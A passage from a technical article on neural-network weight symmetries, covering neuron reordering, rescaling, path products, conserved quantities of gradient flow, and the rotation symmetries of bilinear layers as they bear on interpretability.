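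Sorting also helps with small errors. When the one-weight neurons of the previous section change from 1 and 1 to 1.001 and 0.999, the sorted list moves by exactly the distance between the orbits. For neurons with several weights, *Stability of sorting based embeddings* (2024) proves that the invariants u · sort(Xv) are bilipschitz. Invariants that apply a neural network to each neuron and add up the results can separate all orbits but cannot be bilipschitz. But the guarantee for sorting weakens in wide layers, because the distortion of the full sorted lists is at least proportional to √n, and the best known constructions reach n², whatever the number of weights per neuron.

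### Several hidden layers

In a deeper network, the outgoing weights of one hidden layer are the incoming weights of the next, whose neurons can also change places. With two hidden layers there are three weight matrices. If P₁ and P₂ are permutations of the two layers, then

W₁ becomes P₁W₁, W₂ becomes P₂W₂P₁⁻¹, W₃ becomes W₃P₂⁻¹

and the biases move with their neurons. Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, gives the same rule for any number of layers. According to *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), Hecht-Nielsen first described these symmetries in 1990. We can choose a permutation for each layer freely, but it then acts on two matrices at once.

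Because of this coupling, invariants that treat one matrix at a time can fail to separate different mechanisms. Consider two networks with one input, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. In both, the first layer has incoming weights 1 and 2, and W₂ is the identity matrix, so each neuron in the second layer copies the output of one neuron in the first. The output weights are (3, 4) in one network and (4, 3) in the other.

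Each matrix of one network matches its counterpart in the other up to reordering. W₁ and W₂ are the same in both networks, and swapping the neurons in the second hidden layer turns W₃ from (3, 4) into (4, 3). Neighbouring pairs of matrices also match, since swapping the neurons in both hidden layers preserves the identity matrix W₂ and exchanges 3 and 4. But no single choice of permutations matches all three matrices. Matching W₁ requires leaving the first hidden layer as it is, and matching W₂ then requires leaving the second as it is, so W₃ doesn't match. The networks are equivalent to layers A and B, and on the input 1 they output 11 and 10.

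To distinguish the two networks, an invariant has to combine all three matrices. The product W₃W₂W₁ is invariant because each permutation cancels with its inverse. It equals 11 for one network and 10 for the other.

### Hard cases and easy ones

Deciding whether two deep networks are reorderings of each other is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same up to renumbering their nodes. A graph can be encoded as a network with one neuron in the first hidden layer for each node and one neuron in the second for each edge. An entry of W₂ is 1 if the edge touches the node and 0 otherwise, and all entries of W₁ and W₃ are 1. Permuting the first layer renumbers the nodes, and permuting the second reorders the list of edges. Two such networks are therefore reorderings of each other exactly when their graphs are isomorphic.

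Conversely, a network is a weighted graph, so a method for weighted graphs would also work for networks, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method. *ORGEval* (2025) uses this correspondence for optimisation problems, whose variables and constraints can come in any order.

The ring of six nodes and the pair of triangles from the previous section give two networks with six neurons in each hidden layer. In both, every row and every column of W₂ contains two 1s and four 0s. The two networks lie in different orbits, but both compute 12 ReLU(x), so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them either.

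This gap between weights and functions also appears in work on weight-space networks, which are neural networks that take another network's weights as input. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, study designs that respect reordering. These networks can approximate every continuous quantity that depends only on the function the weights compute, such as accuracy, but not every continuous quantity that is invariant under reordering. A comparable obstacle exists for graphs. *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* (2019) ties approximating all invariant functions of a graph to distinguishing all non-isomorphic graphs.

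The obstacle disappears if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases. We can then sort each layer by bias, which fixes its permutation independently of the others, and compare the weights entry by entry. Random weights satisfy the condition with probability 1, and Dayan and colleagues also tested it on standard pretrained networks. In a layer without biases, we can sort by another quantity that doesn't depend on the order of the previous layer, such as the norm (length) of each neuron's incoming weight vector.

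Generic weights don't need such labels. Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues discuss a theorem about a finite group G with a subgroup H. If a set of invariants generically separates the orbits of G, we can add functions that every member of H preserves, chosen so that no other member of G preserves all of them. Under mild conditions, which polynomials satisfy, the resulting set generically separates the orbits of H.

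The theorem applies to networks with two hidden layers, one input, one output and no biases if we take H to be the reorderings of neurons and G to be all shuffles of the entries within each weight matrix. The sorted entries of each matrix separate the orbits of G. The product W₃W₂W₁ is a sum with one term for each path from input to output, and among all the shuffles only reorderings of neurons preserve it. So the sorted entries and this product are enough for generic weights. They distinguish the networks with outputs 11 and 10, but not the ring from the triangles, which have the same entries and the same product, 12.

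This test would be unreliable on a computer. The entries of a 10 × 10 matrix can be shuffled in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, far more than the distinct values a single number of ordinary precision can take.

### Canonical forms and their jumps

Sorting neurons by bias produces a canonical form, a representative of the orbit chosen by a fixed rule. Two networks lie in the same orbit exactly when their canonical forms are equal. *LexiCan* (2026), which constructs canonical forms for collections of points, notes that a canonical form has a practical advantage over an invariant because it is still a member of the orbit, so standard methods can process it directly.

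*The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) orders the neurons of each layer by increasing norm, after choosing the rescaling that makes the weights as small as possible overall. Other work aligns networks with each other instead of sorting their neurons. In *Sequencing the Neurome* (2024), Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues reconstruct a network's weights from its outputs on queried inputs. Before measuring the error, they search for the equivalent version of their reconstruction that is most similar to the original. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) aligns every network with the same reference network to obtain a canonical form, but the available alignment methods only approximate the best permutation.

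When two different neurons have nearly the same norm, sorting by norm can turn a small weight change into a large change in the canonical form. Take the neurons (3, 4), with norm 5, and (5.001, 0), with norm 5.001. The canonical form lists them in this order, as (3, 4, 5.001, 0). If the weight 5.001 drops to 4.999, the second neuron moves to the front and the canonical form becomes (4.999, 0, 3, 4). The canonical form has moved by about 6.3, more than 3,000 times the 0.002 change in the weight. The sorted projections of the same neurons in the direction (1, 0) move by only 0.002, from (3, 5.001) to (3, 4.999).

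Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that every rule for putting two or more vectors in a canonical order has jumps if the vectors have at least two entries each. For example, two neurons can start at opposite points p and −p in the plane and rotate slowly about the origin by half a turn, which swaps their positions. A continuous rule that puts the neuron at p first must keep that neuron first as it moves, so it ends with −p first. But the collection is now the same as at the start, so the rule must also put p first, which is a contradiction. With one weight per neuron, sorting is continuous because two numbers cannot change places on a line without meeting.

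Some sorting rules are more sensitive to small errors than others. Lexicographic sorting compares neurons by their first entry and uses later entries only to break ties, so if the first entries are all nearly equal, tiny errors determine the whole order. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) measures the effect by counting how many small regions of a fixed size are needed to cover all possible results. For collections of n points with coordinates between 0 and 1, this number grows exponentially with n under lexicographic sorting, but only polynomially for the orbits themselves. Sorting by bias has the same weakness when the biases are close together. If 128 biases lie between −0.1 and 0.1, neighbouring ones are on average less than 0.002 apart.

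Because a canonical form can jump when the weights change slightly, two canonical forms can be far apart even when their orbits are close. If the forms are close, however, the orbits are too, because each form belongs to its orbit. Measuring the distance between orbits requires searching for the reordering that brings the two networks closest together. With all other layers fixed, finding the best order for a single layer is an assignment problem, which computers can solve quickly. Practical methods for matching trained networks are based on this.

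A computation that needs an ordered list can avoid jumps in its output by averaging over several orders. In one version, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel sort the neurons along several fixed directions and give each order a weight that shrinks to zero as two neurons approach a tie in that direction. If no two neurons are equal, n(d − 1) directions are enough. They tested such averages on handwritten digits, turning each digit into 100 points in random order. A classifier reached 85.6% accuracy when it sorted the points along one axis, 88.4% when it averaged over 25 sampled orders, and 25.5% when it left the points in random order. On this task, most of the benefit came from using any canonical form, and continuity added about three percentage points.

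### Duplicate neurons

Swapping two neurons that have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's weights unchanged. The members of a group that leave a point unchanged form that point's stabiliser. Ramakrishnan (2026) shows in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* that, for permutations of a single hidden layer, the stabiliser consists of all ways to permute neurons within each set of duplicates. A layer with three copies of one neuron and two of another has a stabiliser with 3! · 2! = 12 members, so its 120 permutations produce only 10 different weight settings.

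Duplicate neurons don't interfere with separation, since sorted projections and power sums count repeats correctly. The canonical form also remains unique, because both orders of two identical neurons give the same list. However, several permutations lead to it, so if a neuron in one network has a duplicate, it has two equally good matches in the second network. Near-duplicates don't cause large jumps in the canonical form, since swapping two neurons that are 0.001 apart moves it by only 0.0014.

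Duplicate neurons enlarge the fibre. If two identical ReLU neurons both have outgoing weight 2, changing these weights to 1 and 3 preserves the function, but no permutation or rescaling turns one setting into the other. Ramakrishnan proves that for networks with one hidden layer, a nontrivial stabiliser always makes the fibre larger than usual.

In deeper networks, the stabiliser can be nontrivial even when no two neurons have the same weights. In the network built from the ring, each neuron in the first hidden layer feeds a different pair of neurons in the second, but moving all neurons in both layers one place around the ring leaves every weight matrix unchanged. This network has 12 such symmetries, six rotations and six reflections. The network built from two triangles has 72, because each triangle has six symmetries and the two triangles can be swapped. All points in an orbit have stabilisers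 of the same size, so the two networks lie in different orbits, although they compute the same function.

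## Rescaling neurons

To rescale a ReLU neuron, we multiply its incoming weights and any bias by a positive factor λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ. Rescaling even one neuron gives infinitely many equivalent versions of a network, while reordering neurons gives only a finite number. We can rescale different neurons in any order and get the same result.

Similar rescalings exist for every homogeneous activation function. A function σ is homogeneous of degree r if σ(λz) = λʳσ(z) for every positive λ. Dividing a neuron's outgoing weights by λʳ then cancels the effect of multiplying its incoming weights and bias by λ. ReLU has degree 1 and squared ReLU has degree 2.

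Polynomial invariants of rescaling can fail to separate orbits when weights are zero or signs are reversed. Both failures occur in the earlier example of a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, and also in full-size networks.

### Path products

Rescaling a ReLU neuron by 1/5 multiplies its incoming weights by 1/5 and its outgoing weight by 5. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (3, 4), outgoing weight 2 and no bias becomes one with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8) and outgoing weight 10. Multiplying each incoming weight by the outgoing weight gives (6, 8) both before and after rescaling, because the factors 1/5 and 5 cancel along each path from an input to the output.

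For squared ReLU, the same rescaling changes the outgoing weight from 2 to 50, so an invariant product must include two incoming weights. For example, 3 · 4 · 2 and 0.6 · 0.8 · 50 both equal 24.

In *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, Stock and Gribonval (2021) define path products for ReLU networks of any depth. They multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output. They also multiply each hidden neuron's bias by the weights along each path from that neuron to an output. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends the definition to networks with pooling and with skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers.

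We can use path products to compute the network's outputs. On any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. For each output, we take the paths to it whose neurons are all on, multiply each path product by the input value at the start of the path (or by 1 if the path starts at a bias), and add the results to the output's own bias. On the input (1, 1), the example neuron contributes 6 + 8 = 14 both before and after rescaling.

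The number of paths grows quickly with depth. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 neurons and 10 outputs has about 16 billion paths but only 134,784 weights and hidden biases, so most of the path products are redundant. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (Verbockhaven, 2026) proves that, for almost all weights, the number of locally independent path products is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, which is 134,784 − 384 = 134,400 for this network. The proof uses logarithms to turn products into sums, which reduces counting independent products to finding the rank of a matrix of zeros and ones.

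### Zero weights and reversed signs

Stock and Gribonval call a weight setting admissible if every hidden neuron has a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero outgoing weight. They prove that rescaling can turn an admissible setting into any other setting with the same path products and the same sign for each corresponding weight.

The proof recovers the rescaling factors from the path products:

1. In an admissible network, every nonzero weight lies on some path with a nonzero product. Equal path products therefore imply that the same weights are zero in both settings.
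2. Each nonzero weight in the second setting is a positive multiple of its counterpart in the first, because the signs agree. Along any path from an input to an output with a nonzero product, these multiples have a product of 1.
3. Suppose two routes with nonzero weights lead from a hidden neuron to the outputs. We can extend both backwards along the same route to an input, so the multiples on the two routes must have the same product. The inverse of that product is the neuron's rescaling factor.

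In the example, the outgoing weight is the only route to the output. It is multiplied by 5, from 2 to 10, so the factor is 1/5.

The theorem can fail for networks that aren't admissible. A neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 0 has the same path products and signs as one with incoming weights (4, 3) and outgoing weight 0, but no rescaling turns one into the other. No continuous invariant can separate their orbits, since both orbits approach the all-zero neuron. Neither neuron affects the output, so the two networks that the invariants fail to separate compute the same function.

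Reversed signs are a more serious problem. The neuron with incoming weights (−3, −4) and outgoing weight −2 also has path products (6, 8) but computes a different function. Without the condition on signs, the proof above still gives each neuron a nonzero factor, but the factor can be negative. Therefore, 2ʰ different orbits share the path products of an admissible network with h hidden neurons. Networks in different orbits usually compute different functions, although sign changes in several neurons can sometimes compensate for each other.

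To identify the orbit, it is enough to also record the sign of one nonzero outgoing weight for each hidden neuron. We then work backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, this sign determines whether a neuron's rescaling factor is positive. Once we know that the factors in that layer are positive, the same test works for the layer before it.

### Normalised weights

A canonical form avoids the long list of path products. To compute it, we divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their combined length and multiply its outgoing weights by that length. For the example neuron, the length is 5, and the canonical form is (0.6, 0.8) with an outgoing weight of 10.

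In a deeper network, we normalise the hidden layers in order, starting with the first, because normalising one layer changes the incoming weights of the next. For the network with 16 billion paths, the canonical form has only as many entries as the network has parameters.

This form separates orbits in the two cases where path products fail. Reversing the sign of every weight in the example neuron changes its canonical form to (−0.6, −0.8) and −10. Neurons with incoming weights (3, 4) and (4, 3) have different directions even if their outgoing weights are zero. But if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are all zero, they have no direction. In a network with one hidden layer, we can scale the outgoing weights to length 1 instead.

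Normalising neurons can exaggerate differences that hardly matter. Suppose two neurons each have outgoing weight 1, and their incoming weights are (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001). Their weights are only 0.0014 apart, as are their path products, but their canonical forms are about 1.4 apart because their incoming weight vectors are perpendicular.

Another canonical form is the point on the orbit with the smallest sum of squared weights, where a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length. For the example neuron, both lengths are √10, so the sum of squares is 20, compared with 29 for the original weights and 101 for the normalised ones. In this form, the two nearly silent neurons are about 0.045 apart.

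But this form doesn't exist for a neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 0, since a smaller factor always gives a smaller sum. If we represent such neurons by all-zero weights, the form stays continuous but no longer separates their orbits.

In a deep network, changing one neuron's scaling factor also changes the best factors for its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues describe Equi-normalization, an algorithm that searches for the combination of factors giving the smallest weights. Alternating these rescalings with ordinary training steps made training faster and improved test accuracy.

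### Combining rescaling with reordering

Stock and Gribonval note that rescaling and then reordering gives the same set of networks as reordering and then rescaling. For a network with one hidden layer, we can therefore normalise every neuron and then treat the normalised neurons as an unordered collection. The sorted projections from the previous section then separate the orbits of the combined group.

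We can no longer sort the neurons by the norm of their incoming weights, because rescaling changes these norms and normalising makes them all equal to 1 if there are no biases. With one hidden layer, we can instead sort by the product of the incoming and outgoing norms, which is 5 · 2 = 10 for the example neuron. In deeper networks, this product depends on the scale of the neighbouring layers, so it's easier to normalise from the input onwards and sort by the normalised biases, provided that no two biases in a layer are equal.

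The earlier invariant a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ sums the path products of different neurons, so it loses information even when no signs are reversed. Suppose every outgoing weight is 1. The path products of two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) sum to (1, 1), as do those of two identical neurons with incoming weights (0.5, 0.5). But on the input (1, −1), the first pair outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

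### Bilinear neurons

A bilinear neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, l·x and r·x, and multiplies them together. Its outgoing weights d pass the result to the outputs. Multiplying l by a and r by b multiplies the result by ab, so the symmetry is

(l, r, d) becomes (al, br, d/(ab))

Here a and b can be any nonzero numbers. Negative factors work here, unlike for ReLU, because (−l)·x = −(l·x) for every input.

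The invariant that corresponds to the path products is the three-way array d × l × r, which contains every product of one entry from each vector. For example, if l = (1, 2), r = (3, −1) and there is a single outgoing weight d = 4, the array is a matrix with rows (12, −4) and (24, −8). Rescaling with a = −2 and b = 0.5 changes the weights to l = (−2, −4), r = (1.5, −0.5) and d = −4, but the array stays the same.

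If an array of this form is nonzero, it has rank one and determines each of the three vectors up to a factor. For example, every nonzero row of the matrix above is a multiple of r. The three factors must multiply to 1, so they have the form a, b and 1/(ab). The array therefore separates all orbits of neurons with nonzero l, r and d, without any extra signs. If one of the vectors is zero, the array is zero and the neuron contributes nothing.

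Exchanging l and r also preserves the function, but it transposes the matrix. Averaging the matrix with its transpose gives an invariant of both symmetries, with rows (12, 10) and (10, −8). The neuron's output is the quadratic form of this matrix, 12x₁² + 20x₁x₂ − 8x₂². Averaging loses no information about the orbit, because a nonzero product of two linear expressions has only one factorization, up to the order and scale of the factors.

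### Quantities that training conserves

Some quantities stay constant under gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps, but change under rescaling. Calling them "conserved" can therefore cause confusion.

Consider a neuron with incoming weights w, outgoing weight a and no bias. Rescaling doesn't change the training loss L, so the slope of L in the direction of rescaling is zero:

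w · ∂L/∂w = a ∂L/∂a

Gradient flow changes each weight at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight, so ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w · ∂L/∂w and a² at −2a ∂L/∂a. These rates are equal, so ‖w‖² − a² stays constant during training. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives the corresponding conserved quantity for activations that raise their input to the power r. It is the squared length of the incoming weights, including the bias, minus r times the squared length of the outgoing weights.

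The table shows three points on the example neuron's orbit.

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Path products | ‖w‖² − a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2 | (6, 8) | 21 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | (6, 8) | −99 |
| (1.90, 2.53) | 3.16 | (6, 8) | 0 |

Rescaling a neuron can change the conserved quantity, so this quantity is not an invariant of rescaling. Path products are invariant under rescaling, but training changes them.

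As λ grows, ‖w‖² − a² increases along the orbit and takes every real value exactly once. It therefore gives the position within the orbit, while the path products and a sign identify the orbit. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (2022) uses conserved quantities this way to label points along a minimum of the loss. In the network with three hidden layers, the 134,400 independent path products and the 384 conserved quantities, one for each hidden neuron, add up to the number of parameters.

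Not every continuous symmetry has a conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar give the example of a linear network with two layers of 2 × 2 weights. It has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, because rotating the hidden neurons doesn't produce a new one. A symmetry produces a conserved quantity if it moves the weights in a direction that is the gradient of some function. Rescaling moves them in the direction (w, −a), which is the gradient of ½(‖w‖² − a²).

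Real training only approximately conserves these quantities. A step of size η changes ‖w‖² − a² by η² times the difference between the squared lengths of the two gradients. Weight decay, which repeatedly shrinks all weights, shrinks ‖w‖² − a² towards zero. When Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model for a long time with a constant step size, the corresponding quantities for some of its attention weights drifted.

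### What conserved quantities say about mechanisms

In the forum post *PSA*, Bushnaq argues that these conserved quantities are mostly uninteresting because they are just coordinates along directions in which the loss is flat. Neural networks at different positions on the same orbit behave alike, so we can learn little from the conserved values about what happens inside them. By contrast, a ball of gas with high energy behaves very differently from one with low energy.

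This argument is convincing for comparisons between trained networks. The neurons with values 21 and −99 compute the same function, so treating them as different mechanisms would count one mechanism twice.

A commenter on the post pointed out that rescaling does change the gradient. Multiplying a weight by α divides its gradient by α, so a badly scaled neuron's incoming weights can learn much faster than its outgoing weights, or vice versa. The commenter reported that choosing rescalings to minimise the total size of the gradients sped up training and made it possible to train networks of more than 100 layers without skip connections. They added that normalisation layers now seem to have much the same effect.

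Rescaling can also change what a neuron learns. Let p = aw be the example neuron's path products, and let v be the slope of the loss with respect to p. The slope v is the same everywhere on the orbit because the function is the same. Gradient flow changes w at the rate −av and a at the rate −w·v, so p changes at the rate

−(a²v + (w·v)w)

If v = (1, 0), the path products change at a rate of −(13, 12) with the original weights and about −(100.4, 0.5) with the normalised weights. With the original weights, both fall at similar speeds, even though only the first affects the loss at that moment. With the normalised weights, the first falls almost eight times as fast and the second hardly changes. The two neurons therefore compute different functions after a short period of training. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) presents a method for choosing the rescaling to improve the path kernel, the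 matrix that determines these rates.

Conserved quantities can therefore influence which mechanism a network learns, even though they don't identify the mechanism after training. *Get rich quick* (2024) studies how these quantities affect whether learning is lazy, with the network's internal features barely changing, or rich, with the features adapting to the task. In nonlinear networks, starting weights that made earlier layers learn faster could speed up rich learning. In experiments, these weights made the early layers of image-recognition networks easier to interpret. They also shortened the time to grokking, a delayed jump from memorising examples to generalising, in networks trained on modular arithmetic.

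## Rotating neurons in bilinear layers

Reordering and rescaling preserve each neuron's contribution to the output. Bilinear layers also have symmetries that mix neurons, which changes their individual contributions but not the sum.

How much a bilinear layer's neurons can be mixed without changing its function depends mainly on the number of outputs. With one output, there is usually a continuous family of neuron sets that compute the same function. With two or more, the function often determines the neurons up to order, scale and the exchange of each neuron's two incoming vectors.

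### The interaction tensor

A bilinear layer computes D((Lx) * (Rx)), where * multiplies two lists entry by entry. Neuron p has the incoming vectors l and r in row p of L and R, and the outgoing vector d in column p of D. Multiplying out the products shows that output k equals

Σᵢⱼ Tₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, with Tₖᵢⱼ = Σₚ Dₖₚ Lₚᵢ Rₚⱼ

The three-way array T is the sum over all neurons of the arrays d × l × r from the previous section. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed studying bilinear layers through this array because it describes a nonlinear layer using only linear algebra. If the layer has biases, we can include them by adding a constant input of 1.

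For each output k, the entries Tₖᵢⱼ form a square matrix. For the example neuron in the previous section, averaging this matrix with its transpose gave the symmetric part, with rows (12, 10) and (10, −8), and removed the antisymmetric part, with rows (0, −14) and (14, 0). The antisymmetric part contributes −14x₁x₂ + 14x₂x₁ = 0 on every input. It cancels in the same way in every bilinear layer, so only the symmetric part affects the output.

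The function also determines the symmetric part. In the example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the diagonal entries, 12 and −8. The input (1, 1) gives 24, so the off-diagonal entry is (24 − 12 + 8)/2 = 10. Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised arrays are equal, which is why Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues base their similarity score on this array. From here on, "interaction tensor" means the symmetrised array, and "interaction matrix" means its matrix for one output.

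The interaction tensor thus separates all functions, but it doesn't show which weight settings share a function. The rest of this section describes those settings.

These results depend on the layer having no activation function. The gated layers in many current language models also multiply two weighted sums, but first apply a nonlinear function to one of them. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) shows that exchanging the two incoming vectors in these layers generally changes the output. Scaling one vector up and the other down does too, unless the nonlinear function is homogeneous.

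Removing the nonlinearity seems to raise loss only slightly. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that small language models with a standard gated layer needed 6% fewer passes through the data than bilinear ones to reach the same loss, but that the two were almost equal after the same training time. They also gradually removed the nonlinearity from a pretrained model with 1.1 billion weights. After further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than a control model's.

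### The simplest rotation

Suppose each neuron squares a single weighted sum, so l and r are the same vector w, and every outgoing weight is 1. If the rows of W are the vectors w, the output is

(w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² + … = ‖Wx‖²

An orthogonal matrix O rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so replacing W with OW preserves the output. For example, a 45-degree rotation combined with a reflection turns the neurons x₁² and x₂² into (x₁ + x₂)²/2 and (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which also add up to x₁² + x₂².

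The matrix WᵀW is invariant because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW. It is also the interaction matrix of the output. This matrix separates all orbits. If WᵀW = VᵀV, then Wx and Vx have the same length for every x, so the linear map that sends each Wx to Vx preserves lengths. We can extend this map to an orthogonal matrix on the whole hidden space, and that matrix turns W into V.

Unlike the results on path products, this proof has no exceptions for zero weights or reversed signs, because the group of orthogonal matrices is compact. But the orbits can be large. If the incoming vectors of 128 squaring neurons are linearly independent, their orbit has 128 · 127/2 = 8,128 dimensions, and reordering the neurons and reversing the signs of their vectors can reach only finitely many points on it.

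### Outputs with mixed signs

A bilinear neuron with two different incoming vectors is a difference of two squares. If u = l·x and v = r·x are its two weighted sums, then

uv = ((u + v)/2)² − ((u − v)/2)²

Hyperbolic rotations, unlike ordinary ones, preserve a difference of squares. For example, replacing s with 1.25s + 0.75t and t with 0.75s + 1.25t preserves s² − t². This doubles the factor s + t and halves the factor s − t, so a hyperbolic rotation within a single neuron just rescales its two factors.

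With two neurons, something new happens:

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + x₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − x₂)

The neurons on the left contribute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. The right side adds x₂x₃ to one of these products and subtracts it from the other. This changes the function each neuron contributes, so no combination of reordering, rescaling and exchanging incoming vectors can turn one version into the other. Adding and subtracting any multiple of x₂x₃ also leaves the sum unchanged, so the two versions belong to a continuous family.

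To find the whole group, we absorb each outgoing weight into l. A layer with h neurons and one output then computes u₁v₁ + … + uₕvₕ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the two factors that neuron i multiplies. The sum stays the same if we multiply the vector of u's by an invertible matrix A and the vector of v's by the inverse of Aᵀ. The example uses the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). An attention head's queries and keys can be transformed in the same way without changing their dot products.

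Other changes mix u's with v's, such as exchanging the two factors of a single neuron. The full group consists of all linear maps of the 2h numbers u₁, …, uₕ, v₁, …, vₕ that preserve the sum of products. We call this group O(h, h) because the sum can be written as a combination of h positive and h negative squares. More generally, O(p, q) preserves a form with p positive and q negative squares. The pair (p, q), called the form's signature, does not depend on how we write the form as a combination of independent squares.

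The group O(h, h) has h(2h − 1) dimensions, which is six for two neurons. Rescaling accounts for only two of these. We can check the total by counting parameters. With four inputs, the two neurons have 16 incoming weights and the interaction matrix has 10 independent entries, so the weights can move in six directions without changing the function.

If all 2h incoming vectors are linearly independent, the interaction matrix separates the orbits of this group. Suppose two such layers have the same matrix Q. In each layer, Q sends an input to zero exactly when every u and v is zero for that input. Some invertible matrix G therefore turns the u's and v's of one layer into those of the other. Because these numbers can take any combination of values, G must preserve the sum of products, so it belongs to O(h, h).

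Separation can fail when the incoming vectors are linearly dependent. The neurons x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂ cancel, so their interaction matrix is zero, the same as for a pair of neurons with all-zero weights. No invertible map turns nonzero weights into zero weights, but members of the group can bring the cancelling pair's weights arbitrarily close to zero. As in the half-axis problem, no continuous invariant can therefore separate the two pairs.

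### Eigenvectors as one choice of axes

Since many sets of neurons compute the same output, a researcher might look for a standard one. Every symmetric matrix Q has perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1 with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output is

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Pearce and colleagues use this form because its terms don't interact, and because keeping the k terms with the largest absolute eigenvalues gives the best rank-k approximation of Q. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) also treats the eigenvectors as a basis for separating a layer's computations.

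However, the function doesn't require the axes to be perpendicular. Consider two squaring neurons with incoming vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their output is

x₁² + (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² = 1.6 · (2x₁ + x₂)²/5 + 0.4 · (x₁ − 2x₂)²/5

The right side is the eigenvector form. Its top eigenvector, (2, 1)/√5, lies halfway between the two neurons' vectors and has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each. If the network's designer had built the two neurons as separate detectors, the eigenvectors would show their average and their difference rather than the detectors themselves. A network with one neuron per eigenvector would compute the same function, so we can't tell from the output alone which version a network contains.

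Eigenvectors don't always give a unique choice either. The matrix of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, each twice, so we can rotate the eigenvectors freely within each of two planes. Sharkey points out that linear maps do not imply a preferred basis and suggests using the data to choose one, for example by looking for statistically independent directions.

### Rotating the inputs

Rotating the hidden neurons by an orthogonal matrix O replaces the weight matrix W with OW. Rotating the inputs replaces W with WO and the interaction matrix Q with OᵀQO, which generally changes the function. For a single output, rotating the inputs preserves only the eigenvalues of Q, which determine Q up to such a rotation.

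Comparing eigenvalues alone can fail to distinguish different functions. For example, x₁x₂ and (x₁² − x₂²)/2 both have eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, but on the input (1, 1) they equal 1 and 0. If the inputs are pixels, there is no reason to treat the two functions as the same. If the inputs come from an earlier layer, replacing one function with the other can leave the whole network's function unchanged, provided that layer is rotated to compensate.

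When a bilinear layer has several outputs, the eigenvalues of its interaction matrices don't determine the layer up to a rotation of its inputs. For example, two layers with outputs (x₁², x₁²) and (x₁², x₂²) have interaction matrices that all have eigenvalues 1 and 0, but no rotation of the inputs turns one layer into the other. The trace of the product of a layer's two matrices is an invariant that separates them, since it is 1 for the first layer and 0 for the second.

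### How several outputs fix the neurons

Now suppose a layer with two neurons has x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ as separate outputs. The neurons (x₁ + x₃)x₂ and x₃(x₄ − x₂) can produce the sum of these outputs but not the outputs themselves. In fact, no other pair of neurons can, apart from reordering, rescaling and exchanging incoming vectors:

1. Each output is a combination of the two neurons' products. The two outputs are linearly independent, so we can solve for the products, and each product has the form αx₁x₂ + βx₃x₄.
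2. The matrix of a product of two weighted sums has rank at most 2. If α and β are both nonzero, the matrix of αx₁x₂ + βx₃x₄ has rank 4. One of them must therefore be zero.
3. One neuron therefore computes a multiple of x₁x₂ and the other a multiple of x₃x₄. As in the previous section, each product determines the incoming vectors up to order and scale.

The proof assumes that the layer has only two neurons. With a third, two neurons could compute x₁x₂ as x₁(x₂ + x₃) − x₁x₃, and the remaining one could compute x₃x₄. Uniqueness results of this kind apply only to layers with the minimum number of neurons needed to compute the function.

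An eigenvalue calculation can find the neurons. It multiplies the matrix of one mixture of the outputs, such as 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, by the inverse of the matrix of another, such as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. In this example, the product has eigenvalue 2 for the inputs x₁ and x₂ and eigenvalue 1 for x₃ and x₄, so the eigenvalues group the inputs by neuron. These groups don't depend on a choice of perpendicular axes, unlike the eigenvectors of a single interaction matrix.

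If two neurons have parallel outgoing vectors, their eigenvalues in this calculation are equal for every pair of mixtures, so the method can't separate them. For example, if the outputs are x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₅x₆, the neuron for x₅x₆ is fixed, but the other two can mix as before without changing the outputs, so only their combined contribution is identifiable.

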